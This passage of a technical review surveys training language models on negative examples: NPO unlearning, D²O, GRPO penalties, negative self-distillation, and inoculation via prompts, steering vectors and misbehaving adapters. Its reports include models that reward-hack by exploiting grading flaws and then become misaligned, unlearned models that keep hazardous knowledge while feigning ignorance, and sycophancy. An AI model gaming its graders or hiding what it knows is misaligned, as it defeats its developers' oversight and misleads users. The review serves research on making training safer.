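On its own, NPO was much more stable than gradient ascent, and its forget quality levelled off where that of gradient ascent crashed. But NPO alone did not preserve the model's general ability on the larger tasks. Preserving it depended mostly on adding a retain loss, which mattered more as the forget set grew. Gradient ascent still failed with a retain loss, so the successful results needed both NPO and the retain loss.

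Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5 on the 10% task. Utility rose throughout, as they had expected, but they were surprised that forget quality also rose until the weight reached 2, then declined. They suspect that the retained examples preserve the form of a good answer while NPO removes the facts. The model then names the wrong birthplace in a fluent sentence, roughly as the retrained model does. Models trained to say "I don't know" about the forgotten authors often gave the same reply to commonsense questions.

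The retain loss trains the model to imitate good answers, so the best TOFU results depend on good examples as well as bad ones. The NPO half of the loss uses only bad examples.

### Measuring forgetting without a reference model

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), including three of NPO's four authors, trace several of NPO's weaknesses to the reference model. They point out that a model remembers some examples much better than others before unlearning begins. NPO tries to make each example less likely than it was before unlearning, so it wastes effort on those the model barely remembered and does too little to those it had memorised well. They also criticise the weight because it has no effect at the start of training.

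Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and looks at p̄, the average probability per token that the model currently gives the answer (a geometric mean). In its usual form the loss is:

L = (2/β) log(1 + p̄ᵝ)

SimNPO's weight depends on how probable the answer still is under the model. With β = 1, an answer with p̄ = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.95 and one with p̄ = 0.1 gets 0.18, before an adjustment for length. NPO would give both an initial weight of 1. On the 5% TOFU task, SimNPO came closer to the retrained model than NPO did, especially on well-memorised answers.

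Removing the reference model also removes the only term that measures how far the model has drifted. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift far from the original and lose much of their utility, even with a retain loss. NPO's weight shrinks early, which protects the model's other abilities but leaves more of the unwanted material behind. In the TOFU experiments of *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), gradient ascent removed the targeted data more thoroughly than NPO did.

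### Contrasting harmful answers with the model's own

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) reached almost the same loss while working on alignment. In *Negating Negatives*, they argue that people recognise a harmful answer more reliably than a good one. In the preference data they examined, the "good" answers were often only slightly less harmful than the bad ones, and some were toxic. DPO trains a model to make those answers more likely, so they wanted to keep only the human labels on bad answers.

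Their first step was to delete the chosen answer from DPO, which gives log(1 + rᵝ), the NPO loss without its constant. They expected this to damage the model. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), fills the gap with answers that the model writes itself:

L = −log σ( (β/K) Σ log [π(yᵢ|x) / π_ref(yᵢ|x)] − α log [π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)] )

Here y₋ is the answer that people labelled as bad, and y₁ to y_K are the model's own answers to the same prompt. The loss has the form of DPO, but averages over the K answers instead of using one chosen answer. Duan and colleagues used K = 11, so one harmful answer among them would contribute only an eleventh of the positive signal. The averaged answers also keep the model close to text it already writes.

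They tested D²O on Alpaca-7B, an open model from 2023, using about 14,000 prompts. Separate reward models scored harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better). GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with Alpaca's, and the last column counts wins but not ties.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
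| Gradient ascent on bad answers | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| Bad answers only, NPO-style loss | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO on D²O's data | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

Training on bad answers alone reduced harmfulness about as much as DPO did with human-labelled pairs, so the human-chosen answers added little. D²O reduced harmfulness much further. It also beat DPO trained on the full dataset, where DPO scored −3.16 using more than 20 times as many human labels. Accuracy on MMLU did not change, but helpfulness fell.

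To get the model's own answers, which serve as the anchor, Duan and colleagues gave it a variety of instructions, some of which told it to behave morally. Without those instructions, D²O lowered harmfulness only from 1.36 to 1.09. Most of the improvement therefore depended on contrasting bad answers with deliberately good ones, so D²O still needs good answers, even though humans don't have to label them.

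In another experiment, Duan and colleagues added good answers, which GPT-4o had helped to select, to the training of Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78, but harmfulness barely changed, moving from −15.13 to −15.35, which suggests that the bad examples were enough to teach this model what to avoid.

### Damage to utility and honesty

NPO did far more damage in later tests than the TOFU results had suggested. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) examined models that were supposed to have lost hazardous knowledge of biology. They measured forgetting with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark for such knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU and checked whether the models still followed instructions.

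| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after NPO | Instructions followed before | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 58.5 | 43.7 | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.8 | 50.6 | 100% | 76.4% |

On a separate set of general questions, the number of correct answers fell from 1,591 to 53 for Zephyr and from 1,720 to 519 for Llama. NPO did remove the hazardous knowledge, since Llama's accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 71% to 28%. But a model that has lost most of its ability to answer general questions will also do badly on these.

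The severity of the damage depends on the set-up. Gu and colleagues downloaded the NPO models from a public repository rather than tuning the training themselves, and a gentler run might have done less harm. SimNPO was just as unpredictable, leaving Zephyr following instructions 95.4% of the time and Llama 0.8%. But the damage was avoidable. RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activations on the forget set, kept Zephyr's MMLU score at 57.5 and its instruction following at 98.4%.

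Gu and colleagues blame the collapse partly on NPO's loss, which they describe as unbounded, like that of gradient ascent. Their own formula contradicts this, because the loss approaches zero as the bad answer becomes unlikely. The squeezing effect seems to be a better explanation, since they measured that after NPO the models put nearly all their probability on a few tokens, many of them rare or irrelevant.

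The same concentration made Llama appear to admit what it didn't know. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", to the WMDP questions, and Llama chose it 71.0% of the time after NPO. When they replaced that option with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California, the model chose it 71.1% of the time. When they shuffled the options, an NPO model picked "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7%. Both rates are close to the 20% expected from guessing, so the earlier preference was for the last position, regardless of the text there.

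Models trained with other methods were dishonest in different ways. After RMU, Zephyr refused only 1.4% of open-ended questions about the material it was trained to forget, and it often made up answers. Llama refused more often after it was trained to say "I don't know", but it still scored 70.7% on the multiple-choice questions, so it had kept the knowledge and learned to withhold it.

These findings reflect a disagreement about what unlearning should achieve. On TOFU, the ideal model behaves like one that never saw the data, and such a model may confidently make up an author's birthplace. Gu and colleagues count this as a failure because it misleads the user. For privacy, imitating a model that never saw the data makes sense, since even a refusal could reveal that the model once knew something about a person. For medical or safety questions, refusing to answer is more useful than giving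 a fluent but wrong answer.

To get such refusals, Gu and colleagues first applied RMU, then trained the model so that its activations on forgotten topics resembled those it has when generating admissions of ignorance. Their method, ReVa, raised Zephyr's refusal rate on the open questions from 1.4% to 60.9% with almost no loss on MMLU. But only 45.4% of the questions still got a refusal when the user asked again, and in a longer test the rate had dropped to 25.5% by the fifth round.

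Unlearned knowledge can also return. Further training restored it in many of the studies reviewed in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026). *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one form of this recovery became much weaker after NPO.

### When refusals are the penalised examples

NPO suppresses whatever behaviour the supplied examples show, including good behaviour. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the penalised examples are a model's own refusals. They wanted to know whether developers could relax refusals in one domain without changing them in others. A medical chatbot, for example, may need to discuss subjects that a general assistant avoids.

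Refusals fell sharply in the chosen domain, but they also fell in domains the training did not cover. The drop spread more widely when training penalised general safety refusals than when it penalised cybersecurity refusals. In the safety experiments, for instance, the models also refused fewer prompts about social bias. The pattern appeared in two model families, and ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers caused a similar spread.

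This is a form of emergent misalignment, but the NPO training data contained no harmful answers. The models in the insecure-code experiments learned bad behaviour from examples of it, whereas here the penalty weakened a good behaviour that several domains apparently shared. The weakening tended to be greater in domains whose prompts produced more similar internal activations in the model.

Mushtaq and colleagues stopped training before scores on MMLU, a standard knowledge test, could fall by more than a few points. The final scores were close to the originals even where refusals had dropped sharply, so they were almost no use for detecting the loss. Mushtaq and colleagues then added a retain loss on refusals from the other domains and on ordinary harmless requests. This restored much of the lost behaviour but not all of it, and the recovery varied between domains and models. As on TOFU, the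 model needed retained examples of the behaviour it should keep, and here those examples could protect only the domains that the developers had thought to include.

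## Reinforcement learning from wrong answers

NPO trains on a fixed set of bad examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps producing new ones as it trains. For maths problems, a short program can grade each attempt by comparing the final answer with the known solution, so wrong answers are easy to collect. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Automatic grading makes maths a good place to measure how much a model can learn from wrong answers alone.

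### GRPO and Pass@k

The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. Each answer gets a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, which GRPO converts into an advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If six of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. If only two are correct, the figures are 1.73 and −0.58. A mistake therefore counts for more when the model usually gets the problem right. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

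Researchers often measure the results with Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they collect n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate:

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With two correct answers out of eight, Pass@1 is 0.25 and Pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79.

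At large k, the measure favours varied answers. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at every k. A model that has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt scores only 10% at k = 1, but 81% at k = 16.

### Training on right or wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two halves of the training signal separately by training one version of a model only to make its correct answers more likely and another only to make its wrong answers less likely. Both versions used 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight answers to each. The table shows Pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent. PPO is an older algorithm that trains a second model to estimate how well an unfinished answer is going.

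| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Penalties, plus rewards at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

At k = 1, training with penalties alone produced almost all of GRPO's improvement, without using any correct answers. Training with rewards alone did nearly as well at k = 1, but at k = 256 the resulting model solved fewer MATH problems than the untrained model. The MATH results are more reliable than those on AIME, which has only 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points at k = 256 is a single problem. On MATH, penalties alone matched the untrained model at k = 256. They made the model more likely to produce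 solutions it could already find, but did not enable it to solve new problems.

Zhu and colleagues also trained and tested Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off, so that it answered directly instead of writing out long reasoning first. Training with penalties alone raised its MATH score at k = 1 to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scored before this training with thinking on, while training with rewards alone brought no improvement.

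### Why penalties preserve variety

Suppose a model can continue a solution in four ways, each represented by one token. The table shows the effect of one training step of size 1, first when the model writes the faulty step and receives a penalty, then when it writes valid method 1 and receives a reward.

| Next step | Before | After the penalty | After the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty step | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
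| Valid method 1 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Valid method 2 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Nonsense | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Both updates make the faulty step less likely. But the reward also lowers the probability of valid method 2, while the penalty raises it. With repeated rewards, the model settles on whichever correct method it found first. Zhu and colleagues measured this by the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. Entropy stayed close to its original level with penalties alone and fell quickly with rewards alone. Penalties also stop once the model no longer makes a mistake, while rewards continue.

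The penalty lowers the faulty token's logit by 1 − p, just as gradient ascent does, but the model does not collapse. The main difference is that the model generates its own wrong answers. It writes a token with a probability of 0.001 only about once in a thousand attempts, so that token's logit falls by p(1 − p) on average, or about 0.001.

When Zhu and colleagues trained models with penalties alone, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps. It did not decline when they added rewards at a tenth of the penalties' weight. They tested only Qwen models, which are strong at maths before this training starts. When a penalty lowers the probability of a wrong answer, a weaker model may have no good alternative to shift that probability to.

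### Correct answers that fail to gain probability

Penalizing wrong answers can also keep correct answers from becoming more likely. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a model a single GRPO update on each problem, resetting the weights between problems, and measured how much more likely its correct answers became. For many problems, their likelihood barely rose, and for some it fell. They call this lazy likelihood displacement, after the similar effect in DPO. Without the penalties, the gains were often several times larger.

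Penalising wrong answers did the most harm to correct ones when the wrong answers were nearly right. One problem asked how many odd prime numbers there are below 30. A correct answer listed the primes, listed the odd numbers and counted the nine numbers that appeared in both lists. A wrong answer also listed the primes correctly, but then left out 29 and counted eight. GRPO penalises every token of the wrong answer equally, including the correct list of primes, so it also discourages the same steps in the correct answer. Some other answers were marked wrong because they gave the right number in the wrong format.

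Near misses, such as the plausible solutions that Di and colleagues trained a model to write, are informative, but penalising every part of them is risky. Deng and colleagues extended the theory behind the CHES score to estimate how much the penalty on each token harms the correct answers.

Dropping the penalties altogether did worse than GRPO, which keeps them. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8% over five maths tests when trained on rewards alone, compared with 41.1% with GRPO. Deng and colleagues instead developed NTHR, which reduces the penalty on the tokens that did the most harm to correct answers. It raised the average in all five of their comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points, but the tests were small. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-3B, came almost entirely from solving five more problems on a 40-problem test, while its scores on MATH500 and OlympiadBench fell.

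### Collapse in search agents

The same effect can ruin training when models use tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), models given a factual question wrote a search query, read passages from Wikipedia, and then either searched again or answered. With GRPO, the reward fell to zero within 300 steps for all four Qwen2.5 models tested.

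The probability of correct answers was an earlier sign of collapse than the reward. In one run, it stagnated, then declined slowly between steps 60 and 120 while the reward was still rising. The probability then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

Shared steps again seem to be the main cause. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer's search. Penalising those answers made good queries less likely. Gradient ascent pushes harder on less likely tokens, so each drop in probability made the next one larger. Search results made this worse because they contain text unlike the model's own, and the model gives lower probability to whatever it writes after such text.

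The remedy, LLDS, adds a loss term that protects answers with an advantage of zero or more. The term applies only when an update has made a whole action, such as a query, less likely, and only to the tokens that lost probability. With LLDS, training stayed stable for all four models, and the 7-billion-parameter base model's average accuracy over seven question sets rose from 35.0% to 48.0%.

The 3-billion-parameter base model's accuracy rose from 31.2% to 44.0% with a version that protects the final answer less, which encourages further searches. Deng and colleagues report this as a gain of 45.2%, but the relative increase between their scores is 41%. The GRPO figures come from the best checkpoint before each collapse, so the collapsed models do not inflate the measured benefit.

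### Sound steps in wrong solutions

A model should be able to learn something by imitating wrong answers if they contain correct steps. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on 19,000 solutions by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, all with wrong final answers. The fine-tuned model scored 41.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 10.0% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Training on the same number of correct solutions to the same problems gave 52.8%. R1 is much stronger than Qwen2.5 14B, so most of the gain probably came from learning to check its work and try other approaches, as R1 does even in its failed solutions.

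These wrong solutions can contain correct steps. In one, the model had to sum the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. It correctly found 14 terms, from 105 to 196, but added 105 and 196 to get 299 instead of 301, which gave a total of 2,093. It then added the terms one by one and got the correct total, 2,107, but still gave 2,093 as its final answer. Penalizing every token equally would discourage the successful check as much as the mistake.

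Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a smaller grading model check each step of the wrong solutions, and halved the penalty on steps that both marked correct. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way after it had already learned from R1's solutions. Its average score on three maths tests and a coding test was 68.5%, compared with 67.4% when all steps were penalised equally. Fine-tuning the same model on correct solutions alone lowered its average from 66.1% to 64.6%, so in this case the wrong solutions were useful as negatives even after the model had learned R1's style.

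### Negative Self-Distillation

The methods described so far need an answer key to identify mistakes. In Negative Self-Distillation (NSD), Pei and colleagues replace the key with a bad version of the model. The model solves a problem, then reads its solution and writes an instruction that begins "You are a student who" and describes a bad habit likely to spoil the solution's most fragile step. The instruction also forbids the check that would catch the error.

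A frozen copy of the original model then reads the solution twice, once with this instruction and once without it. It writes nothing. It only computes the probability of each token that the model in training has already written, which gives p_neg with the instruction and p_ref without it. The difference determines which tokens to penalise:

G = max(0, p_neg − p_ref)

If the careless instruction raises a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.7, the gate G is 0.3. A comma with a probability of 0.95 in both readings has a gate of zero, so it escapes the penalty. The full loss for a token with a current probability of p is:

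L = G / (2 − p) + α × p_ref × log(p_ref / p)

The first term is the penalty. It passes the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), through the σ function, which gives 1/(2 − p) and keeps the result between 0.5 and 1. The gradient with respect to the token's logit is:

G × p(1 − p) / (2 − p)²

This is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 0.125 G. At p = 0.99 it is only about 0.01 G, whereas the ordinary unlikelihood loss would give 0.99 G. Tokens with probabilities this high are mostly punctuation and fixed phrases, and the gate sometimes lets them through because of small random differences between the two readings.

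The second term, with α = 0.01, roughly estimates the KL divergence from the frozen copy, using one token at a time. Lowering this term always requires making the written token more likely, so the training is not purely negative. When p and p_ref are both 2/3, the penalty outweighs this push once G exceeds about 0.018.

Pei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on MATH problems without using the answers. The table shows the average percentage-point change in score across seven maths tests, with thinking off. The comparison method trains the model to imitate a copy that can see the correct solution.

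| Model | Negative Self-Distillation | Imitating a copy that sees the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +2.3 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +7.5 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +6.0 | +0.3 |

A copy that can see the solution has no need to express doubt, so a model that imitates it learns to sound confident. For Qwen3-4B, imitation reduced expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", from 3.6 to 2.2 per answer, while NSD raised them to 7.5.

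Both terms of the loss mattered. Without the KL term, the model drifted far from the frozen copy and training collapsed after about 120 steps, as the gate stopped picking out useful tokens. The careless instruction mattered much less. On four of the tests, Qwen3-4B gained 7.8 points with the standard method and 7.3 with instructions based on the question alone. Replacing the instruction with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage worked nearly as well. In a reinforcement learning version of the training, the Wikipedia passages worked best for all three models. The model therefore does not have to describe its own flaws, since distracting text seems to be enough.

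### Better reasoning or a change of mode

Part of the gain may come from switching on an ability the model already had. In *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, with thinking off, to move away from a copy that had seen a solution. They used no gate or KL term. The model's answers grew longer whether the copy had seen a correct or a wrong solution. The model began to write out long reasoning as if thinking were on, and its accuracy rose sharply but stayed below that of the untrained model in thinking mode. The answers then grew until they hit the 28,000-token limit, and accuracy collapsed. The same training did not improve a model that had no thinking mode.

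Pei and colleagues also started from Qwen3 models with thinking off, and their method also increased expressions of doubt. After NSD, Qwen3-4B scored 35.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 75.8% for the original model with thinking on. With thinking on, NSD raised the average across seven tests by 3.0 points, but more than half of that came from a 12-point gain on OlympiadBench, and the other six tests gained an average of 1.5 points. The same concern applies to the Qwen3-4B result of Zhu and colleagues, but not to their results with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has no separate thinking mode.

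Other experiments with negative teachers had similar problems. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) reports that a model pushed away from a copy of itself that had been given the solution briefly beat the original, then became wordy without reasoning. The method in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) stops pushing the model away once the copy's entropy collapses. Across five models, it matched GRPO's accuracy in a tenth to a half of the training steps.

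Baumann and colleagues found a more direct remedy in pairing the negative teacher with a positive one. The model moves towards a copy that has seen a correct solution and away from one that has seen a wrong solution. For each token, the training signal is:

½ log(p₊ / p₋)

Here p₊ and p₋ are the token's probabilities under the two copies. Both copies are biased toward short, confident answers, so this bias largely cancels, much as the style of online comments does in DExperts. Accuracy improved steadily, and answer length stayed under control without GRPO.

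### When nobody can certify a good answer

Unlike an answer key, many checks can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. A program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes may still have bugs. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026), between 21% and 65% of Qwen3-4B's programs that passed the public tests were wrong, depending on the benchmark. When the model checked maths answers for errors, 96% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but so were 46% of those it accepted, and it caught only one in eight of the wrong answers.

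Rewarding every answer that passes such a check would reinforce many mistakes. Xu and colleagues therefore apply the NPO loss to the rejected answers and never reward the accepted ones. They multiply the penalty by the share of the group that passed. If every answer failed, there is no penalty, because there is no evidence that the removed probability would move to better answers. Across five benchmarks of code, logic and maths, Qwen3-4B's average Pass@16 rose from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for GRPO using the same imperfect checks. Qwen3-8B's rose from 44.9% to 52.1%, compared with 48.3% for GRPO.

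Alignment often has the same asymmetry. A reader can show that an answer is abusive or contains a false statement, but can rarely prove that an answer is honest. This is a reason to trust penalties more than rewards. However, penalties shift probability to other answers, and that shift is harder to control than in maths, where an answer key also catches the model's next mistake. If a monitor catches one lie in eight, the penalties can shift probability to the kinds of lie it misses.

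Variety is also less clearly an advantage for safety. Pass@k measures the best of many attempts, which suits maths because someone who can check the answers can generate 256 and keep a correct one. Safety depends more on the worst attempt, as did the toxicity probability in the DExperts experiments. A model that keeps a wide range of answers may also keep rare harmful ones.

The training signal in RLHF also separates good answers from bad ones less cleanly, because developers usually compare the reward models' scores within a batch. Zhu and colleagues point out that the same answer can then earn a reward in a weak batch and a penalty in a strong one.

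NSD is easier to transfer because it requires no answer key. A developer could prompt a copy of the model to flatter users, then train the model away from the tokens that this prompt makes more likely. Pei and colleagues tested the method only on maths, where they could use known answers to check whether training had helped. Given their results with irrelevant Wikipedia passages, an improvement would not prove that the training had targeted flattery. A developer would have to compare the flattering prompt with an irrelevant one, using a measure of flattery that the model had not simply learned to satisfy.

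## Adapters trained to misbehave and then discarded

A bad model can also protect another model without any penalty. Inoculation methods supply an unwanted trait from outside while a model trains on flawed data, so that training puts less pressure on the model to learn the trait itself. The developer then removes the outside source, which can be an instruction in the prompt, a vector added to the activations or a LoRA adapter trained to misbehave.

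Ordinary training raises the logit of each token in the data with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. Suppose an answer in the data gives reckless advice in French, and the model gives one reckless word in it a probability of 0.1. Training then raises that word's logit with a strength of 0.9. If an attached adapter has raised the probability to 0.9, the strength falls to only 0.1. The adapter does not make French more likely, so the model still has to learn the French words. Once the developer removes the adapter, the reckless word's probability should fall back to near 0.1.

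A penalty would instead push down the reckless word's logit. This can weaken a habit the model already has, but it also moves probability to other words, which may be better or worse. Inoculation avoids that problem, but it mostly keeps the model from learning new habits and leaves existing ones in place.

In an early version of this approach, *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) trained a small set of extra parameters, called security vectors, on 100 harmful answers. Training alternated between the vectors and the main weights, using the same answers, so that the vectors would keep working as the main weights changed. The researchers then kept the vectors frozen and active while fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat, and switched them off afterwards. This stopped the model from learning to misbehave from 1,000 harmful answers, but the model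 could still learn a new answer format and facts about invented people.

### Asking for the trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting uses an instruction to supply the trait. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. They put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When tested without the instruction, the trained model answered in English and often used capitals, though less often than after ordinary training.

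They then trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model still learned to write insecure code but rarely gave misaligned answers to other questions. A more specific instruction, which told the model that its code often contained subtle errors, also worked. A near-copy that left out the errors did not, so the instruction had to describe the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong instruction cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters.

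Anthropic describes using the method on examples of cheating on programming tests. The developers instruct the model to cheat during training and leave the instruction out afterwards. In a later discussion of the post *Inoculation prompting*, one of the researchers argued that the instruction works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training would not strengthen the cheating persona.

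MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation prompting in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. Their models learned to exploit flaws in how tasks were graded (reward hacking) and began to misbehave in other ways. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation prompting reduced this emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude.

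Keeping a model from learning an undesirable behavior does not necessarily teach it the desired one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected users' false claims about greatest common divisors.

### Adding the trait to the activations

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, supplies the trait through a persona vector, a direction in a model's activations tied to that trait. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), Grant, Gillioz and colleagues compute the vector v as the difference between the average activations for answers that show a trait, such as being evil, and for answers that show its opposite. Fierro and Roger used the same kind of subtraction for the activation steering that they compared with contrastive weight steering.

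During fine-tuning, the developer adds a multiple of the vector to the activations h at one layer:

h_new = h + εv

The number ε sets the strength. After training, the developer stops adding the vector.

Grant and colleagues compared steering with prompting by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on evil answers. To compare the methods at similar strengths, they trained on evil answers in capital letters and chose settings that preserved about half of the capitals in the model's answers. The model scored 37.5 out of 100 for evil with steering, 31.5 with prompting and 91.9 with neither. Stronger settings of either method prevented nearly all the evil behaviour but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals.

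The two methods differed more when the model was already evil. Steering during further training on evil data lowered the final score by 61.0 points compared with training without protection, while prompting lowered it by 0.7. This prompting used instructions drawn at random from a set of three. A single fixed instruction did somewhat better on a moderately evil model, but still much worse than steering.

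Strong steering resembles a penalty, which may explain the difference. The vector made the evil answers easiest to predict at ε = 0.75. Above that, it supplied more of the trait than was needed to fit the data, and training pushed the model's activations in the opposite direction. At ε = 2, the average loss on the evil answers was 3.97 with the vector and 3.70 without it. The inoculation instructions lowered the loss to 3.36. After training, the steered model's activations pointed less in the evil direction than the original model's did.

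Grant and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the gradient directly. When they trained without the steering vector but forced the gradient's component along the evil direction to point away from evil, the score after one epoch was 0.5 instead of 90.0. But removing that component during preventative steering only weakened the protection, raising the score from 23.6 to 43.2. The push away from evil therefore explains only part of the effect.

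### Training and freezing a bad adapter

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) supply the unwanted trait through a LoRA adapter. In one of their setups, the wanted trait was answering in French and the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment. They had a language model rewrite the answers to 5,000 ordinary chat requests so that they were egregiously misaligned. They then trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on the rewritten answers and froze the adapter.

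Next, they attached a second adapter, the task adapter, and trained only that one, on reckless advice about extreme sports that GPT-4.1 had translated into French. They kept the bad adapter active throughout this training and then discarded it.

They tested the model on 48 questions outside the training data, asking each one ten times. They counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model scored it above 50 out of 100 for coherence and above 70 for harmfulness. The inoculation adapter reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the model answered in French about as often with either method.

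The bad adapter was trained on general chat rather than sports advice. In six setups, Riché and colleagues also trained bad adapters on the task adapter's requests, paired with answers that showed only the unwanted trait. On average, these suppressed the trait no better than the bad adapters trained on general chat, so a developer may be able to reuse one bad adapter across several tasks.

The trait the adapter is trained on matters. A random adapter of the same size gave about the same results as ordinary training. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait provided some protection, but clearly less than one trained on the right trait.

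### Nine pairs of traits

Riché and colleagues tested the method on nine pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, using models from five families.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Citing academic sources | Misalignment from bad medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical terms | Misalignment from risky financial advice |
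| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Qwen3 32B | Advertising products | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Llama 3.1 70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B, base version | Capital letters | Sycophancy |

They compared adapters with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, a KL penalty computed on neutral text, and concept ablation fine-tuning. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes directions linked to the unwanted trait from the model's activations during training.

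To average results across such different traits, they rescaled each score:

scaled score = (score − original model's score) / (reference score − original model's score)

The reference for the unwanted trait was a model trained on the flawed data without protection. If misalignment was 5% in the original model, 45% after unprotected training and 13% after training with an adapter, the scaled score would be 8/40, or 0.2. The reference for the wanted trait was a model trained on clean data.

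On average, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly, but the model learned less of the wanted trait than with prompting or steering. Riché and colleagues therefore added gates, which scale down parts of the bad adapter by a factor between 0 and 1. The gate values are learned during task training and can change with every token. This version preserved about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed more of the unwanted one.

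A third version also multiplies the task adapter's contribution by 1 − g, so the task adapter contributes less where the bad adapter contributes more. This version preserved about as much of the wanted trait as unprotected training, but it suppressed the unwanted trait only about as strongly as preventative steering did. Concept ablation and the KL penalty gave worse trade-offs on average.

The confidence intervals are too wide to show how much better adapters are than the strongest alternatives, and the results varied greatly between setups. However, the selection of results favoured the alternatives, because Riché and colleagues reported the best of three variants for prompting and steering in each of the four misalignment setups but trained only one basic adapter per setup. A developer would also have to choose an adapter version before training, without a reliable way to predict which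 will work best.

### Traits that no prompt brings out

Inoculation prompting works poorly if the model cannot or will not follow the instruction, whereas training a bad adapter only requires data from which the model can learn the trait. Three of the nine setups tested this difference.

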